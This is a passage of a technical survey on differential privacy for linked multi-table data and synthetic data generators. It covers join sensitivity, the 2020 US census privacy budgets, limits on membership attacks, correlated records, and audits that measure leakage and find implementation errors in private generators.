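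The one-row definition in that comparison comes from Ghazi, Hu and colleagues (2023). *Differentially Private Data Release over Multiple Tables* studies how accurate any generator can be when analysts join tables before they count. Under its definition, neighbouring databases differ by one row in one table, regardless of foreign keys.

Deleting one row can still remove many rows from a join, and in the worst case all of them. For example, if a customer has 40 orders, deleting only that customer's row from the Customers table removes 40 rows from the join of Customers and Orders.

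For this reason, the shop cannot protect privacy just by joining the tables and giving the result to a private single-table generator. Such generators often keep the number of rows exact, so an attacker could tell a join of n rows from an empty one. Adding a random number of dummy rows afterwards does not fix this, because the dummies scatter over all possible combinations of values and few of them land where the real rows were.

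Ghazi and colleagues instead add the noise first:

1. Find Δ, the largest number of joined rows that one row can affect, and add positive noise to it.
2. Add noise to the size of the join, scaled to the noisy Δ.
3. Start from a table of that size in which every combination of values is equally common.
4. Use the exponential mechanism to pick a query that the table answers badly, and measure the true answer with noise.
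5. Shift weight towards the combinations that would correct the answer, and repeat from step 4.
6. Publish the average of the tables from all rounds.

Let OUT be the number of rows in the join and α the largest error over all queries in a set Q. Each query is a weighted count with weights between −1 and 1. For two tables, this method achieves

$$\alpha = O\!\left(\left(\sqrt{\text{OUT}\,(\Delta+\lambda)} + (\Delta+\lambda)\sqrt{\lambda}\right) f_{\text{upper}}\right),$$

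where λ = (1/ε) log(1/δ). They also prove that no private algorithm can guarantee a much smaller error:

$$\alpha \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\min\left\{\text{OUT},\ \sqrt{\text{OUT}\cdot\Delta}\; f_{\text{lower}}\right\}\right).$$

The symbols O and Ω̃ hide constants, and Ω̃ also hides logarithmic factors. If D is the set of possible joined rows, the two remaining factors are

$$f_{\text{lower}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\log|D|}}, \qquad f_{\text{upper}} = f_{\text{lower}}\sqrt{\log|Q|\,\log(1/\delta)}.$$

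The lowest achievable worst-case error grows with the square root of the product of the join's size and the influence of its most influential row. For a single table of n rows, it grows with √n.

The proof of the lower bound starts with a hard single table of OUT/Δ rows and joins each row to Δ rows of a second table, which makes every true answer Δ times as large. Dividing the join's query answers by Δ therefore gives answers for the single table, and an error of α on the join becomes an error of α/Δ. Earlier work shows that the error on the single table must be at least about √(OUT/Δ) · f_lower, and multiplying by Δ gives the bound.

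For the shop, OUT is 58,000 and Δ is 40, so √(OUT · Δ) is about 1,520. If every customer had one order and the join were the same size, it would be about 240. As a share of OUT, the error is proportional to √(Δ/OUT), so a join with a 40 times larger Δ needs 40 times as many rows to be equally accurate, as a simple count would.

The bound applies to the worst database for a large and deliberately difficult set of queries, with a very small δ, so a generator may do better on the shop's data. One designed to preserve only a few dozen marginals can do better, for example. But no row-level generator can guarantee accurate answers to every such set of queries on joined tables when some rows have thousands of partners.

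The same limit applies to entity-level generators. If each row of the hard table stands for a customer and the Δ linked rows are that customer's orders, removing the customer and the orders has the same effect on the join as removing the customer's row alone, so the argument still holds.

The method can do better when only a few customers have many orders. Ghazi and colleagues group the values that link the tables by how many rows share them, generate a separate dataset for each group, and combine the results. For the shop, customers with 4 orders contribute about 390 to the error term and those with 40 about 894. The sum of 1,284 is 16% below the original 1,520. The gain is larger when the data are more uneven. In one of their examples, the gain grows with the sixth root of the number of rows, so it would be about tenfold for a million rows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

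### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau had to accept these losses of accuracy in its 2020 releases. It protected its table of people and its table of housing units separately. For the first detailed release, which states use to draw voting districts, it set ε at 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, or 19.61 in total (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021).

A later release, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, added much more detail. Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File*, give its privacy budgets as ρ ≈ 4.96 for persons and ρ ≈ 7.70 for households. Here ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise because the ρ values of successive measurements add up. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of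 about 26 for persons and 34 for households.

Each budget covers a change to one record in its file. A person who moves can change two household records, the one they leave and the one they join. If b records change, the privacy loss bound rises to b²ρ, so for that person the household file's bound can reach 4ρ, or about 31. The guarantee also excludes some figures that the bureau published exactly, such as each state's population and the number of housing units in each block.

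With these large budgets, the published counts are accurate for most purposes. The number of children under five was off by an average of 9.5 per county and 5.3 per tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people). The number of two-person households was off by 36 per county and 12 per tract. Noise is a bigger problem in single blocks. The bureau gave each block-level query about persons a ρ of only 0.0011, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 30 before later processing. Many blocks have fewer than 30 residents.

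Protecting the files separately also made them inconsistent, so some blocks have occupied homes in one file but no residents in the other. Cumings-Menon and colleagues explain that requiring consistency might have made the optimisation too large to compute.

Neither file could provide statistics that link people to their households, such as the number of children who live with a married couple. The bureau published these in a later release that had its own algorithm. *PHSafe* (Sexton, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes this algorithm, which joins each person to their household, keeps at most τ people per household, counts them by category and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. τ is 10 for most tables and 6 for those about children.

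The privacy unit is one person's record, but removing one person can change many rows of the join. Suppose a husband is removed from the data. His household's row changes from "married couple" to another type, which amounts to deleting one row and adding another. Each can join with up to τ people, so this makes up to 2τ changes. In the persons table, the husband's row is also deleted, and truncation may now keep someone it had left out, which adds two more. The sensitivity is therefore 2τ + 2, or 22 when τ = 10, compared with 2 for a count of households alone.

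The privacy loss, ρ, depends on the square of that ratio, which is 121. For a national count with a 90% margin of error of 500, Sexton and colleagues list a ρ of 0.005238 if the count joins people to households and 0.000044 if it covers only households. This is one of the clearest published measurements of how much a join increases privacy loss, because both figures use the same unit, noise distribution and margin. The margins include error from noise but not from dropping people in households that exceed the limit.

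The release has eight tables, which cover only the nation and the states. The listed budgets still add up to a ρ of about 2.5 for a change to one person's record, half the total for the persons file, whose tables go down to single blocks. More than half of the 2.5 went to one table, on children's living arrangements by race in each state, for which the bureau wanted a margin of 20.

By the same formula, adding one joined count per county, with τ = 10 and a margin of 20, would need a ρ of about 3.3, more than the whole release used. A count of households with the same margin would need about 0.03. Such comparisons between releases are approximate because the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* notes that ρ can have slightly different meanings in different products.

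The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the purpose of the new privacy system, but found that it substantially delayed the data, made some of the data worse and led to "sizable cutbacks in available data". Privacy noise was only one reason for the cutbacks. Cumings-Menon and colleagues say that some tables were moved to other releases because their detailed ethnic categories would have made the computation much larger. The missing tables are easy to overlook in a debate about accuracy because error figures cover only published statistics.

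### When row-level privacy may be enough

One can reasonably argue against giving up accuracy for entity-level privacy when most people have only a few rows. Suppose the shop counts its orders, without leaving any out, and publishes the count with noise of scale 10, for a row-level ε of 0.1. By group privacy, the 9,500 customers with 4 orders each have an ε of 0.4, and the 500 customers with 40 orders each have an ε of 4.

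The shop could guarantee everyone an ε of 0.4 by setting τ = 40, which would raise the noise scale to 100, or by setting τ = 4, which would keep the scale at 10 but drop 31% of the orders. For 95% of customers, neither option gives better protection than the row-level release. The real choice in this example is between giving the heaviest customers weaker privacy and leaving out most of their orders.

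Row-level privacy seems defensible here if the orders are not very sensitive and the shop reports the ε for heavy customers as well as for typical ones, as Facebook did for its data on web links. The case is stronger if something outside the data limits each person to a few rows, such as a law that allows one ballot per election. The case is weak for hospital records, because the sickest patients would tend to get the least protection.

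The advantage also disappears when analysts join the tables. If the shop counts orders by the customer's age band, deleting the row of a customer with 40 orders removes 40 orders from the count, even under the one-row definition. A row-level ε of 0.1 then requires noise of scale 400, four times the scale required for a customer-level ε of 0.4.

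## What a privacy budget promises against membership attacks

In return for the lost accuracy, a small ε limits how well any membership attack can work. Suppose an attacker sees a synthetic database and has to decide whether Customer 1 was in the real one. Whatever method the attacker uses, some outputs lead to the answer "member" and all others to "non-member". Call the first set S. If Customer 1 was in the data D, the attacker answers "member" with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the TPR. If the shop had deleted Customer 1 first, leaving D′, the attacker would wrongly answer "member" with probability Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], which is the FPR. The definition of differential privacy covers every set S, so

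$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The attacker may use a neural network, coin flips or years of computing time, since all of these are post-processing. Applying the definition in the other direction, to the outputs outside S, gives a second limit:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta.$$

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves the converse. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if it keeps every attack within both limits for every pair of neighbouring databases.

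The table applies both limits at an FPR of 0.001 with δ = 0. The last column assumes that half of the people the attacker tests are members.

| ε | e^ε × 0.001 | Highest possible TPR | Members among those flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.148 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22 | No real limit (99.995%) | 99.9% |

The first limit becomes useless at ε = ln 1,000, or about 6.9, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1. At an FPR of 1%, this happens at an ε of about 4.6.

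*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that when δ = 0, an attacker who starts from even odds can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that someone is a member. At ε = 5 this limit is about 99.3%, so the attacker can be almost certain about the people they flag, even if they miss 85% of members. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion can reach at most 1.6% at ε = 0.5, but 60% at ε = 5.

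The usual tiny δ hardly changes these figures, but a δ of 0.01, which part of the PGB benchmark uses, would by itself allow an attack to identify 1% of members with no false positives.

### Ten rows instead of one

These upper bounds apply to one protected unit. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) follows standard practice in assuming that each unit is a single record, but this assumption is usually wrong for linked data.

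At a row-level ε of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.001, a membership attack on one row can have a true positive rate of at most 0.0016. By group privacy, a customer with ten rows has an ε of 5, which raises the limit to about 0.15, 90 times as high. If the row-level δ is 0.00004, the customer's δ adds almost another 0.01. For a customer with 14 or more rows, the limit exceeds 1 and so no longer restricts the attack. The true positive rate of an attack on a single order would still be limited to 0.0016, which is one reason why audits of single rows can underestimate what leaks about whole users, as *Finding Connections* argues.

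### Why the ceiling is not a forecast

Most attacks should do much worse than the ceiling. The noise has to protect the customer who contributes most, so it protects everyone else better than ε indicates. If the shop counts its orders with τ = 40 and ε = 1, the noise has scale 40. A customer with 4 orders changes the count by only 4, so their ε for this release is 0.1.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) say in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* that the attacker in the definition, who knows every other record, is often unrealistically strong. Suppose the shop published its exact number of Leeds customers. Someone who knew where the other 9,999 customers lived could work out whether the last one lived in Leeds. Someone who knew only that about 12% of customers live there would already expect a figure within about 65 of 1,200, so they would learn almost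 nothing about any one person. However, Humphries and colleagues cite experiments by Nasr and others in which the strong attacker reached the theoretical ceiling.

The guarantee covers even the most revealing output the algorithm could produce, however unlikely that output is. For example, 100 counts with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10 under basic composition. If a customer adds 1 to every count, an output reaches a privacy loss of 10 only if all 100 noise draws fall on the side that suggests the customer is in the data, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^30.

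The privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averages about 0.5 here and stays below about 2 in 95% of releases. By a normal approximation, even an attacker who knew all the other records would have a TPR of only about 2% at an FPR of 0.001. An ε of 10 would allow a TPR of almost 100% at the same FPR. Loose accounting can therefore explain much of the gap between the attack success that a large ε allows and the success that attacks achieve.

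### The No Free Lunch argument

The limit on attacks compares two databases that are identical except for one protected unit. But if something about a person were different, other people's records would often be different too. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) bases a general argument on this dependence. Any useful release lets readers tell some databases apart, such as a network with many friendships from one with few. If one person's secret determines which of those two networks exists, anyone who knows this can infer the secret from the release. A release that hid every secret in every conceivable population would be useless, so any promise about what attackers can infer needs assumptions about the data.

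*Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) gives an example with a social network of insects. A hive has two queens, and every other pair of insects cooperates with a fixed probability that is higher if the queens cooperate than if they do not.

Suppose the hive has 100 insects and the two probabilities are 60% and 40%. The network then has about 2,970 edges if the queens cooperate and about 1,980 if they do not. Publishing the number of edges with an edge-level ε of 0.1 adds noise of scale 10. An attacker who guesses "cooperating" whenever the published number exceeds 2,475 will almost never be wrong. At an FPR of 0.001, the formula for ε = 0.1 would give a TPR of at most 0.0011, but this attack has a TPR of nearly 1.

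The release still satisfies edge-level privacy, which makes it hard to tell the real graph from a neighbouring graph that lacks only the queens' edge and keeps the other 2,970 or so. But a hive with that neighbouring graph would practically never exist, so the guarantee does not protect the queens.

Protection against an attacker who knows everything else does not always cover attackers who know less. In the hive example, someone who already knows all the other relationships learns nothing new about the queens from the release, but someone who knows only how hives work learns their secret.

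At the same ε, node-level privacy would add noise with a scale of 990, which would hide the queens' relationship fairly well in this small hive. But in a hive of 2,000 insects, the attacker would again almost always be right.

Human networks are less extreme, and Hehir and colleagues prove two results that cover some milder cases. If edges are independent, an edge-level ε limits attacks on a single edge. If the presence of one edge changes the probability of any pattern in the rest of the network by a factor of at most e^α, the limit holds with ε + α in place of ε.

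That α can be large. Suppose two random customers have a 1% chance of being friends, but a 50% chance if they have many friends in common. The odds rise by a factor of 99, so α is at least 4.6. At ε = 0.5 and an FPR of 0.001, the lowest ceiling this result can give is about 16%, rather than 0.16%.

Attackers can make similar inferences about people's traits. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers used a person's social ties to infer sensitive information from differentially private answers. They also mention that relatives' genomes can reveal how susceptible someone is to a disease.

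### Attacks that exceeded the usual bound

Humphries and colleagues tested how dependence affects membership attacks. They attacked classifiers trained with DP-SGD, not synthetic data, but the mathematics is the same. They measured an attack's advantage, TPR − FPR, and proved that if members and non-members are independent draws from one population, it is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

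With a negligible δ, this is about 46% at ε = 1 and 0.5% at ε = 0.01. Applying the limit on TPR to an experiment that attacks many people at once requires the same assumption. Under the replacement convention, replacing one member with a fresh draw from the population changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The removed person is then in the same position as any other non-member. This argument fails if non-members come from a different population.

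Humphries and colleagues used standard attacks that were not designed to exploit dependence. They ran each attack twice, first with members and non-members from different groups, then after shuffling the two groups together.

- In a set of US census records, they used a clustering algorithm to find two dissimilar groups and trained on 10,000 people from one of them. At ε of 1 and above, the attacks came close to separating members from non-members perfectly.
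- In another test, all the members were women and half of the non-members were men. They deleted the gender column. An attack on a model with ε = 0.01 did about as well as one on a model with balanced training data and no privacy.
- With more natural divisions, such as one hospital against three others or one Portuguese school against another, the attacks also did better than on shuffled data. The increase was smaller for hospitals in one region of Texas.

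Dependence could also make the attacks less accurate. When most members were men, the attacks did worse than guessing, because they flag people whose income the model predicts well, and women's incomes were easier to predict.

These results show that the usual bound can fail badly outside its assumptions, but not that the models revealed much about individual members. A model trained on women learns to predict women's incomes, so the attack would also flag women who were never in the training data. Humphries and colleagues' own tests support this. On 2,500 new people with the same gender balance as the training data, the models' accuracy was very similar to their accuracy on members, especially at low ε, so an attack based on prediction errors would hardly separate the two groups.

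The inference can still harm people. If a clinic trains on nearly all of its patients, an attacker who learns that someone resembles those patients has good reason to think that person is a patient there. An audit, however, should draw members and non-members from the same population. Otherwise an attack may exceed the privacy budget's limit on attack success even though the generator satisfies its privacy guarantee.

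### The causal reading

Humphries and colleagues say that their findings do not show a flaw in differential privacy. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) explain why in detail in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Because Byron inherited some of his genes from Ada, both of their answers would reveal information about her.

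Suppose the survey publishes the number of people with the disease at ε = 0.5. Changing only Ada's answer changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65. Changing Ada's genes could change Byron's answer too, and the factor could then reach 1.65², or about 2.7. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's answer, however she and Byron are related, but it does not place the same limit on the effect of her genes or on what readers can infer about them.

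Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to this limit on the effect of one data point, if the limit holds for every possible population. The equivalence holds even when data points are not independent, whereas a limit of ε on what an attacker can infer requires either independent data points or an attacker who already knows all the other data points.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, apply the same reasoning to the US census. They count an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's own data caused it. Their example is a large study of volunteers that ended in 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. From its results, an insurer can infer that a chain smoker born after the study ended has a high risk of lung cancer, but the study cannot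 have breached that smoker's privacy because it never held their data. They therefore compare what an attacker believes after the real release with what the attacker would have believed if the person's record had been replaced first. Comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after the release would count every scientific discovery as a breach.

Differential privacy seems best understood as a causal guarantee, which limits what an attacker can learn about a person because their data were included. Both sides of the debate agree on the mathematics, and the alternative reading would rule out research that most people want. But the causal reading works best when each person has their own data and could choose to withhold it, which is often not true of linked data.

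Hehir and colleagues point out that in edge-level privacy, it is unclear whose choice the two neighbouring graphs represent, because no one person decides whether to report a friendship. Node-level privacy is easier to interpret, since a person might refuse to take part. But if Customer 1 introduced two friends to each other, their friendship stays in the graph after Customer 1 is deleted.

The causal reading is also less reassuring for families. Each of five relatives may correctly reason that their own record adds little, yet if all five join, the release may reveal much about the gene they share. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes that group privacy still protects small groups. If ε is 0.5 for one person, it is 2.5 for the five relatives together, which limits an attack to a TPR of 1.2% at an FPR of 0.001. Fifty relatives would have practically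 no protection as a group.

Researchers have tried to make the guarantee account for dependence between records. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one method that multiplies the sensitivity by the number of correlated records. Pufferfish, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, lets the designer specify which secrets to protect and which populations are plausible. But *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that the right amount of noise for Pufferfish is so hard to compute that current implementations handle only very small releases.

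For most publishers, a larger privacy unit, such as a household, is probably more practical. It does not solve the problem for a social network, where chains of friends may connect almost everyone and the unit has no obvious boundary.

If the entity-level ε is small, the shop can truthfully tell each customer that deleting their records first would have only slightly reduced the chance of the release exposing them. It should not tell customers that nobody can infer whether they were in the data.

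### What the guarantee leaves out in linked data

Tables that the designer declares public have no protection. In a graph, the list of people can be one of these tables. Hehir and colleagues note that edge-level privacy does not protect people's attributes, and that researchers often assume node identities are also public. In that case, the ceiling on TPR applies only to attacks on friendships.

The schema is normally public too. It consists of the names of tables and columns, the keys between them and the permitted values. A hospital that publishes a schema with a table of addiction treatments reveals that it keeps such records, but not whose they are. The permitted values are riskier, because a list of product categories built from actual orders can expose a category's only buyer. Such a list should come from a public catalogue or be built using part of the privacy budget.

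Facts about a whole group also remain visible. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* discusses private studies that link people's Likes on social media to sensitive traits. Anyone can then apply the finding to a person whose Likes are public, even if that person was never in the study. Similarly, if a synthetic version of the shop's data showed that customers who buy a certain combination of foods usually also buy diabetes supplies, a flatmate who saw a customer's groceries could infer that the customer probably buys those supplies too.

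Finally, other people's records can contain information about a person. A post shared by a group of friends stays in the data after one friend's records are deleted. A child's hospital record may mention an inherited condition, which stays in the data after the mother's record is deleted. Making the household the protected unit would cover the child who lives with her, but not a sister in another city.

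## Measured leakage from private single-table generators

Researchers attack particular generators to measure how much they actually leak, which the limit on attack success does not show. So far, they have mostly attacked single-table generators. Their results matter for linked data because relational generators reuse the same parts. Alim and colleagues build each table with an existing generator such as MST or AIM, and PrivLava fits a single-table model to its household table. If one of these parts exceeds its share of the privacy budget, the guarantee for the whole database fails.

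In the influential early study *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso ran generators many times with and without one target record. They then trained a classifier to tell the resulting datasets apart using simple statistics, such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. It was often easy to detect whether an outlier had been in the input data, even from the output of some generators that were supposed to be differentially private. The study did not try to measure ε, but Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro did so for six implementations of private generators in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024).

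### From attack results to a lower bound on ε

An audit tests one pair of neighbouring databases, D and D′, which differ in a target record. It has four steps:

1. Run the generator thousands of times on each database.
2. Use some of the outputs to train a classifier that guesses whether an output came from D or D′, and others to set its threshold.
3. Count the classifier's mistakes on the remaining outputs.
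4. Calculate upper confidence limits for the two error rates and convert them into a value of ε.

Let ᾱ be the upper limit for the false positive rate and β̄ the upper limit for the share of members that the attack misses. Rearranging the two limits on attack success gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\; \ln\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\; 0\right\}.$$

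Suppose the shop audits a generator with a stated ε of 1 and a negligible δ. It tests 1,000 outputs generated with the target in the training data and 1,000 generated without it. The attack detects the target in 300 of the first group and wrongly reports it in 50 of the second. The raw rates give an estimated ε of ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.79, but some of that could be luck. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, puts the miss rate at no more than 72.8% and the false-positive rate at no more than 6.5%. The audit's lower bound on ε is therefore ln(0.272/0.065), or about 1.42, with 95% confidence. This exceeds the stated ε of 1, so the generator breaks its guarantee.

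With only 100 outputs of each kind and the same rates, the bound would be 0.63, and the shop would miss the problem. Even a perfect attack on 1,000 outputs of each kind can show only that ε is at least about 5.6, because the upper confidence limits on the attack's error rates stay above zero.

If a generator uses only Gaussian noise, the auditor can use a more efficient method. The generator's outputs on D and D′ are at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. The auditor estimates μ from the error rates and converts it to ε. Annamalai and colleagues estimate that auditing an ε of 10 takes about 22 outputs with this method, compared with millions for the general formula.

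An audit can show that a generator violates its privacy guarantee but cannot prove that the guarantee holds, because a low leakage estimate may only mean that the attack was weak.

### How close measured leakage comes to the stated ε

Annamalai and colleagues audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, training 10,000 models for each audit. PrivBayes and MST fit graphical models to noisy marginals, and DPWGAN trains an adversarial network with noisy gradients.

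The attacker had one of three levels of access: the synthetic data only, the synthetic data and the fitted model, or the training process, where the attacker could replace the target's gradient. Differential privacy should hold at all three levels. The table shows the measured ε when the stated ε was 4, on tiny databases designed to make the target as easy to detect as possible.

| Implementation | Synthetic data only | Fitted model | Training process |
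|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer library | 4.35 | 4.62 | not tested |
| PrivBayes, Hazy library | 2.64 | 3.35 | not tested |
| MST, SmartNoise library | 0 | 3.22 | not tested |
| MST, NIST contest code | 0 | 2.06 | not tested |
| DPWGAN, NIST contest code | 0 | far below 4 | 2.88 |

The paper's summary gives values that differ from some of these by up to 0.14. Only the first implementation clearly exceeds the stated ε here. Most real attackers see only the synthetic data, but Annamalai and colleagues concluded that current attacks of that kind were too weak to measure the leakage, so the zeros don't show that there is no leakage.

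A newer audit has overturned that conclusion for MST. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) compared a database of ten identical records with the same database plus one completely different record. At a stated ε of 1 and a δ of 0.01, the generators' accounting implies μ = 0.45, and the audit measured about 0.43. When the generators used two-column marginals, the audit's attack reached about the same value from the synthetic data alone.

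Ganev and colleagues attribute the zero leakage that earlier audits measured at small ε to the choice of threshold. An auditor who picks the threshold with the highest estimated leakage on a validation set can get so many false positives that the final bound falls to zero. Ganev and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

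At δ = 0.01, a μ of 0.45 corresponds to an ε of about 0.80, and a μ of 0.43 to about 0.75. MST and AIM therefore protect people slightly better than the stated ε of 1 requires, because they convert ε into noise conservatively. The measured leakage is also small in practice. At μ = 0.43, the best possible attack has a TPR of about 0.4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

This is good evidence that the noise in MST and AIM works as intended, but the audit fixed the marginals in advance, so it did not test the step that selects them. It also used a Bayesian interval, which often gives higher estimates than Clopper-Pearson but may not have the stated error rate.

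### Leakage as ε rises

When a generator works correctly, measured leakage generally rises with ε. For the contest version of DPWGAN, attacks on the training process gave estimates of 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31 at stated ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Estimates for both versions of MST also rose steadily with ε when the attacker could see the fitted model.

Attacks on ordinary records show the same trend. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, designed an attack that exploits the way generators choose marginals. The attacker knows which generator produced the data and has records from a similar population. The attack works as follows:

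1. Run the generator 50 times on samples of the population data and record which marginals it selects. Each run can stop there, before it generates any rows.
2. For each selected marginal, find the share of synthetic rows that have the target's values, and divide it by the share in the population data.
3. Add up these ratios, weighting each marginal by how often the generator selected it.

In symbols, the score of a target t is

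$$\zeta(t) = \sum_F w_F\, \frac{P_{\text{synth}}(F(t))}{P_{\text{pop}}(F(t))},$$

where F is a marginal, F(t) is the target's cell in it and w_F is its weight. If 2% of the shop's synthetic customers were over 60 and lived in York, compared with 1% of the population, that marginal would contribute a ratio of 2. A high total suggests that the real data contained the target.

The next table gives the results for 1,000 demographic records with 15 columns. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. The Private-GSD generator evolves a dataset until it matches noisy marginals.

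| ε | MST | PrivBayes | Private-GSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 90% | 66% |

Each figure averages 30 trials and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results at ε = 1 and below are close to guessing. With δ = 0, an ε of 1 would allow an AUC of up to 73%, and an ε of 10 would allow almost 100%. The attacks stay well below these limits partly because Golob and colleagues chose their targets at random, and outliers would probably be easier to detect.

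Larger datasets reduced leakage in most cases. With 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the attack did worse against MST and Private-GSD, but hardly any worse against PrivBayes.

The attack is also fast. At ε = 10 it took 14 minutes against MST, while a leading attack that trains on 500 complete synthetic datasets took about four and a half hours and was less accurate. Against Private-GSD, it took six minutes, compared with 19 days of processor time for the leading attack. Publishers should therefore not assume that membership attacks require too much computation to be a concern.

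Groups of related records leak more than single records. In a 2023 competition, Golob and colleagues had to identify whole households of at least five people in datasets of 10,000 records. Their score was a version of (TPR − FPR + 1)/2 weighted toward confident guesses, and random guessing again gives 50%. At ε = 10 they scored 79% against MST and 71% against PrivBayes, above the AUCs for single people even though the dataset was ten times as large. The stated ε covered one person, so the bound for a household of five was ε = 50.

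### Equal ε, unequal leakage

Two generators with the same ε can leak very different amounts of information. At ε = 1,000, the attack by Golob and colleagues had an AUC of 90% against PrivBayes and 66% against Private-GSD. No publisher should use such a large ε, but the gap already appears at ε = 100.

The ranking also depends on the data. On records about Californian housing, again at ε = 1,000, Private-GSD leaked the most, at 80%, followed by PrivBayes at 75% and MST at 69%. One dataset is therefore not enough to show that one of these generators is safer than another. The PrivBayes code used in these experiments also had known bugs, which may have affected its results.

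Some differences in leakage come from how a generator uses its privacy budget. On a table with 15 columns, MST measures 14 pairs of columns, while PrivBayes at a large ε may relate one column to as many as four others. Counts over more columns are finer and can single out a person more easily. For neural generators, Ponomareva and colleagues report that models trained with different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps can leak significantly different amounts at the same ε and δ.

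Other differences in measured ε do not reflect real differences in leakage. PrivBayes uses the replacement convention for ε and MST uses the add-or-remove convention, so a measured ε of about 3.3 does not mean the same for both. An attack may also suit one implementation better than another, so the lower measured ε of MST's contest code does not prove that it protects people better than the SmartNoise version.

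### Column ranges taken from the real data

Generators based on marginals need a fixed list of possible values for each column. For numeric columns, they divide the range into bins. Many implementations read that range from the real data without adding noise or counting this against the privacy budget. Taking a contribution bound from the real data leaves the same kind of gap in the privacy guarantee.

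Suppose one of the shop's customers spent £9,000 last year and nobody else spent more than £1,000. If the generator makes 20 equal bins from the real range, each bin is £450 wide with that customer in the data and £50 wide without. Noise can then put synthetic customers in bins above £1,000, which would not exist without the big spender. Anyone who knew the other customers' spending would recognise the difference, however much noise the generator added to its counts.

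In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025), Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 4,898 wines. They used the attack by Stadler and colleagues to target a wine with values of 289 and 440 in two columns, where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5. The preprocessing and the generator each had an ε of 1. When the code estimated the ranges privately, that step used half of the preprocessing budget and binning used the other half. The attack was almost perfect against both PrivBayes and MST when the code read the ranges from the real data. When the ranges were fixed in advance or estimated privately, its success fell to chance in all but one case.

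With the same preprocessing budget, the attack stayed near chance even when the generator's own ε was 1,000. That ε offers practically no protection, so the result shows a weakness in the attack. The attack relies on a few summary statistics per column and seems to detect leaked ranges much better than anything else the model leaks. Some early findings of leakage from private generators may therefore reflect faulty preprocessing more than faulty models.

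Estimating column ranges with differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly. In *The Importance of Being Discrete*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) measured an average loss of about 4% across six generators and three datasets. The loss was about 2.5% for three methods of choosing bins and 8% for PrivTree, which was still the most accurate of the four. Taking the ranges from a public source, such as a census codebook, avoids this loss. There seems to be little excuse for reading ranges directly from the real data, yet the practice is common. Ganev and colleagues point out that AIM's creators wrote in an appendix that they "cheat" in this way.

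### How often errors explain excess leakage

Four of the six implementations that Annamalai and colleagues audited took categories or ranges from the real data. With datasets of 1,000 ordinary records, an attack on the synthetic data alone exposed all four, at stated values of both 1 and 4. They also found several other errors:

- An older version of PrivBayes in DataSynthesizer added too little noise. The audit measured 2.03 at a stated ε of 1 and 3.92 at 2, which correctly suggested that the true ε was about twice the stated one.
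- The Synthcity library's DPWGAN reused the same random seed, so its "random" noise was the same every time.
- The contest version of DPWGAN used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training. With a batch size of 1, the audit measured an ε of 35.8 at a stated value of 0.1, but found no violation at 1 or 4.

The last case is an exception to the rule that leakage rises with ε, because the code switched to a different accounting method at small values of ε. NIST's expert reviewers had checked this code and missed the error.

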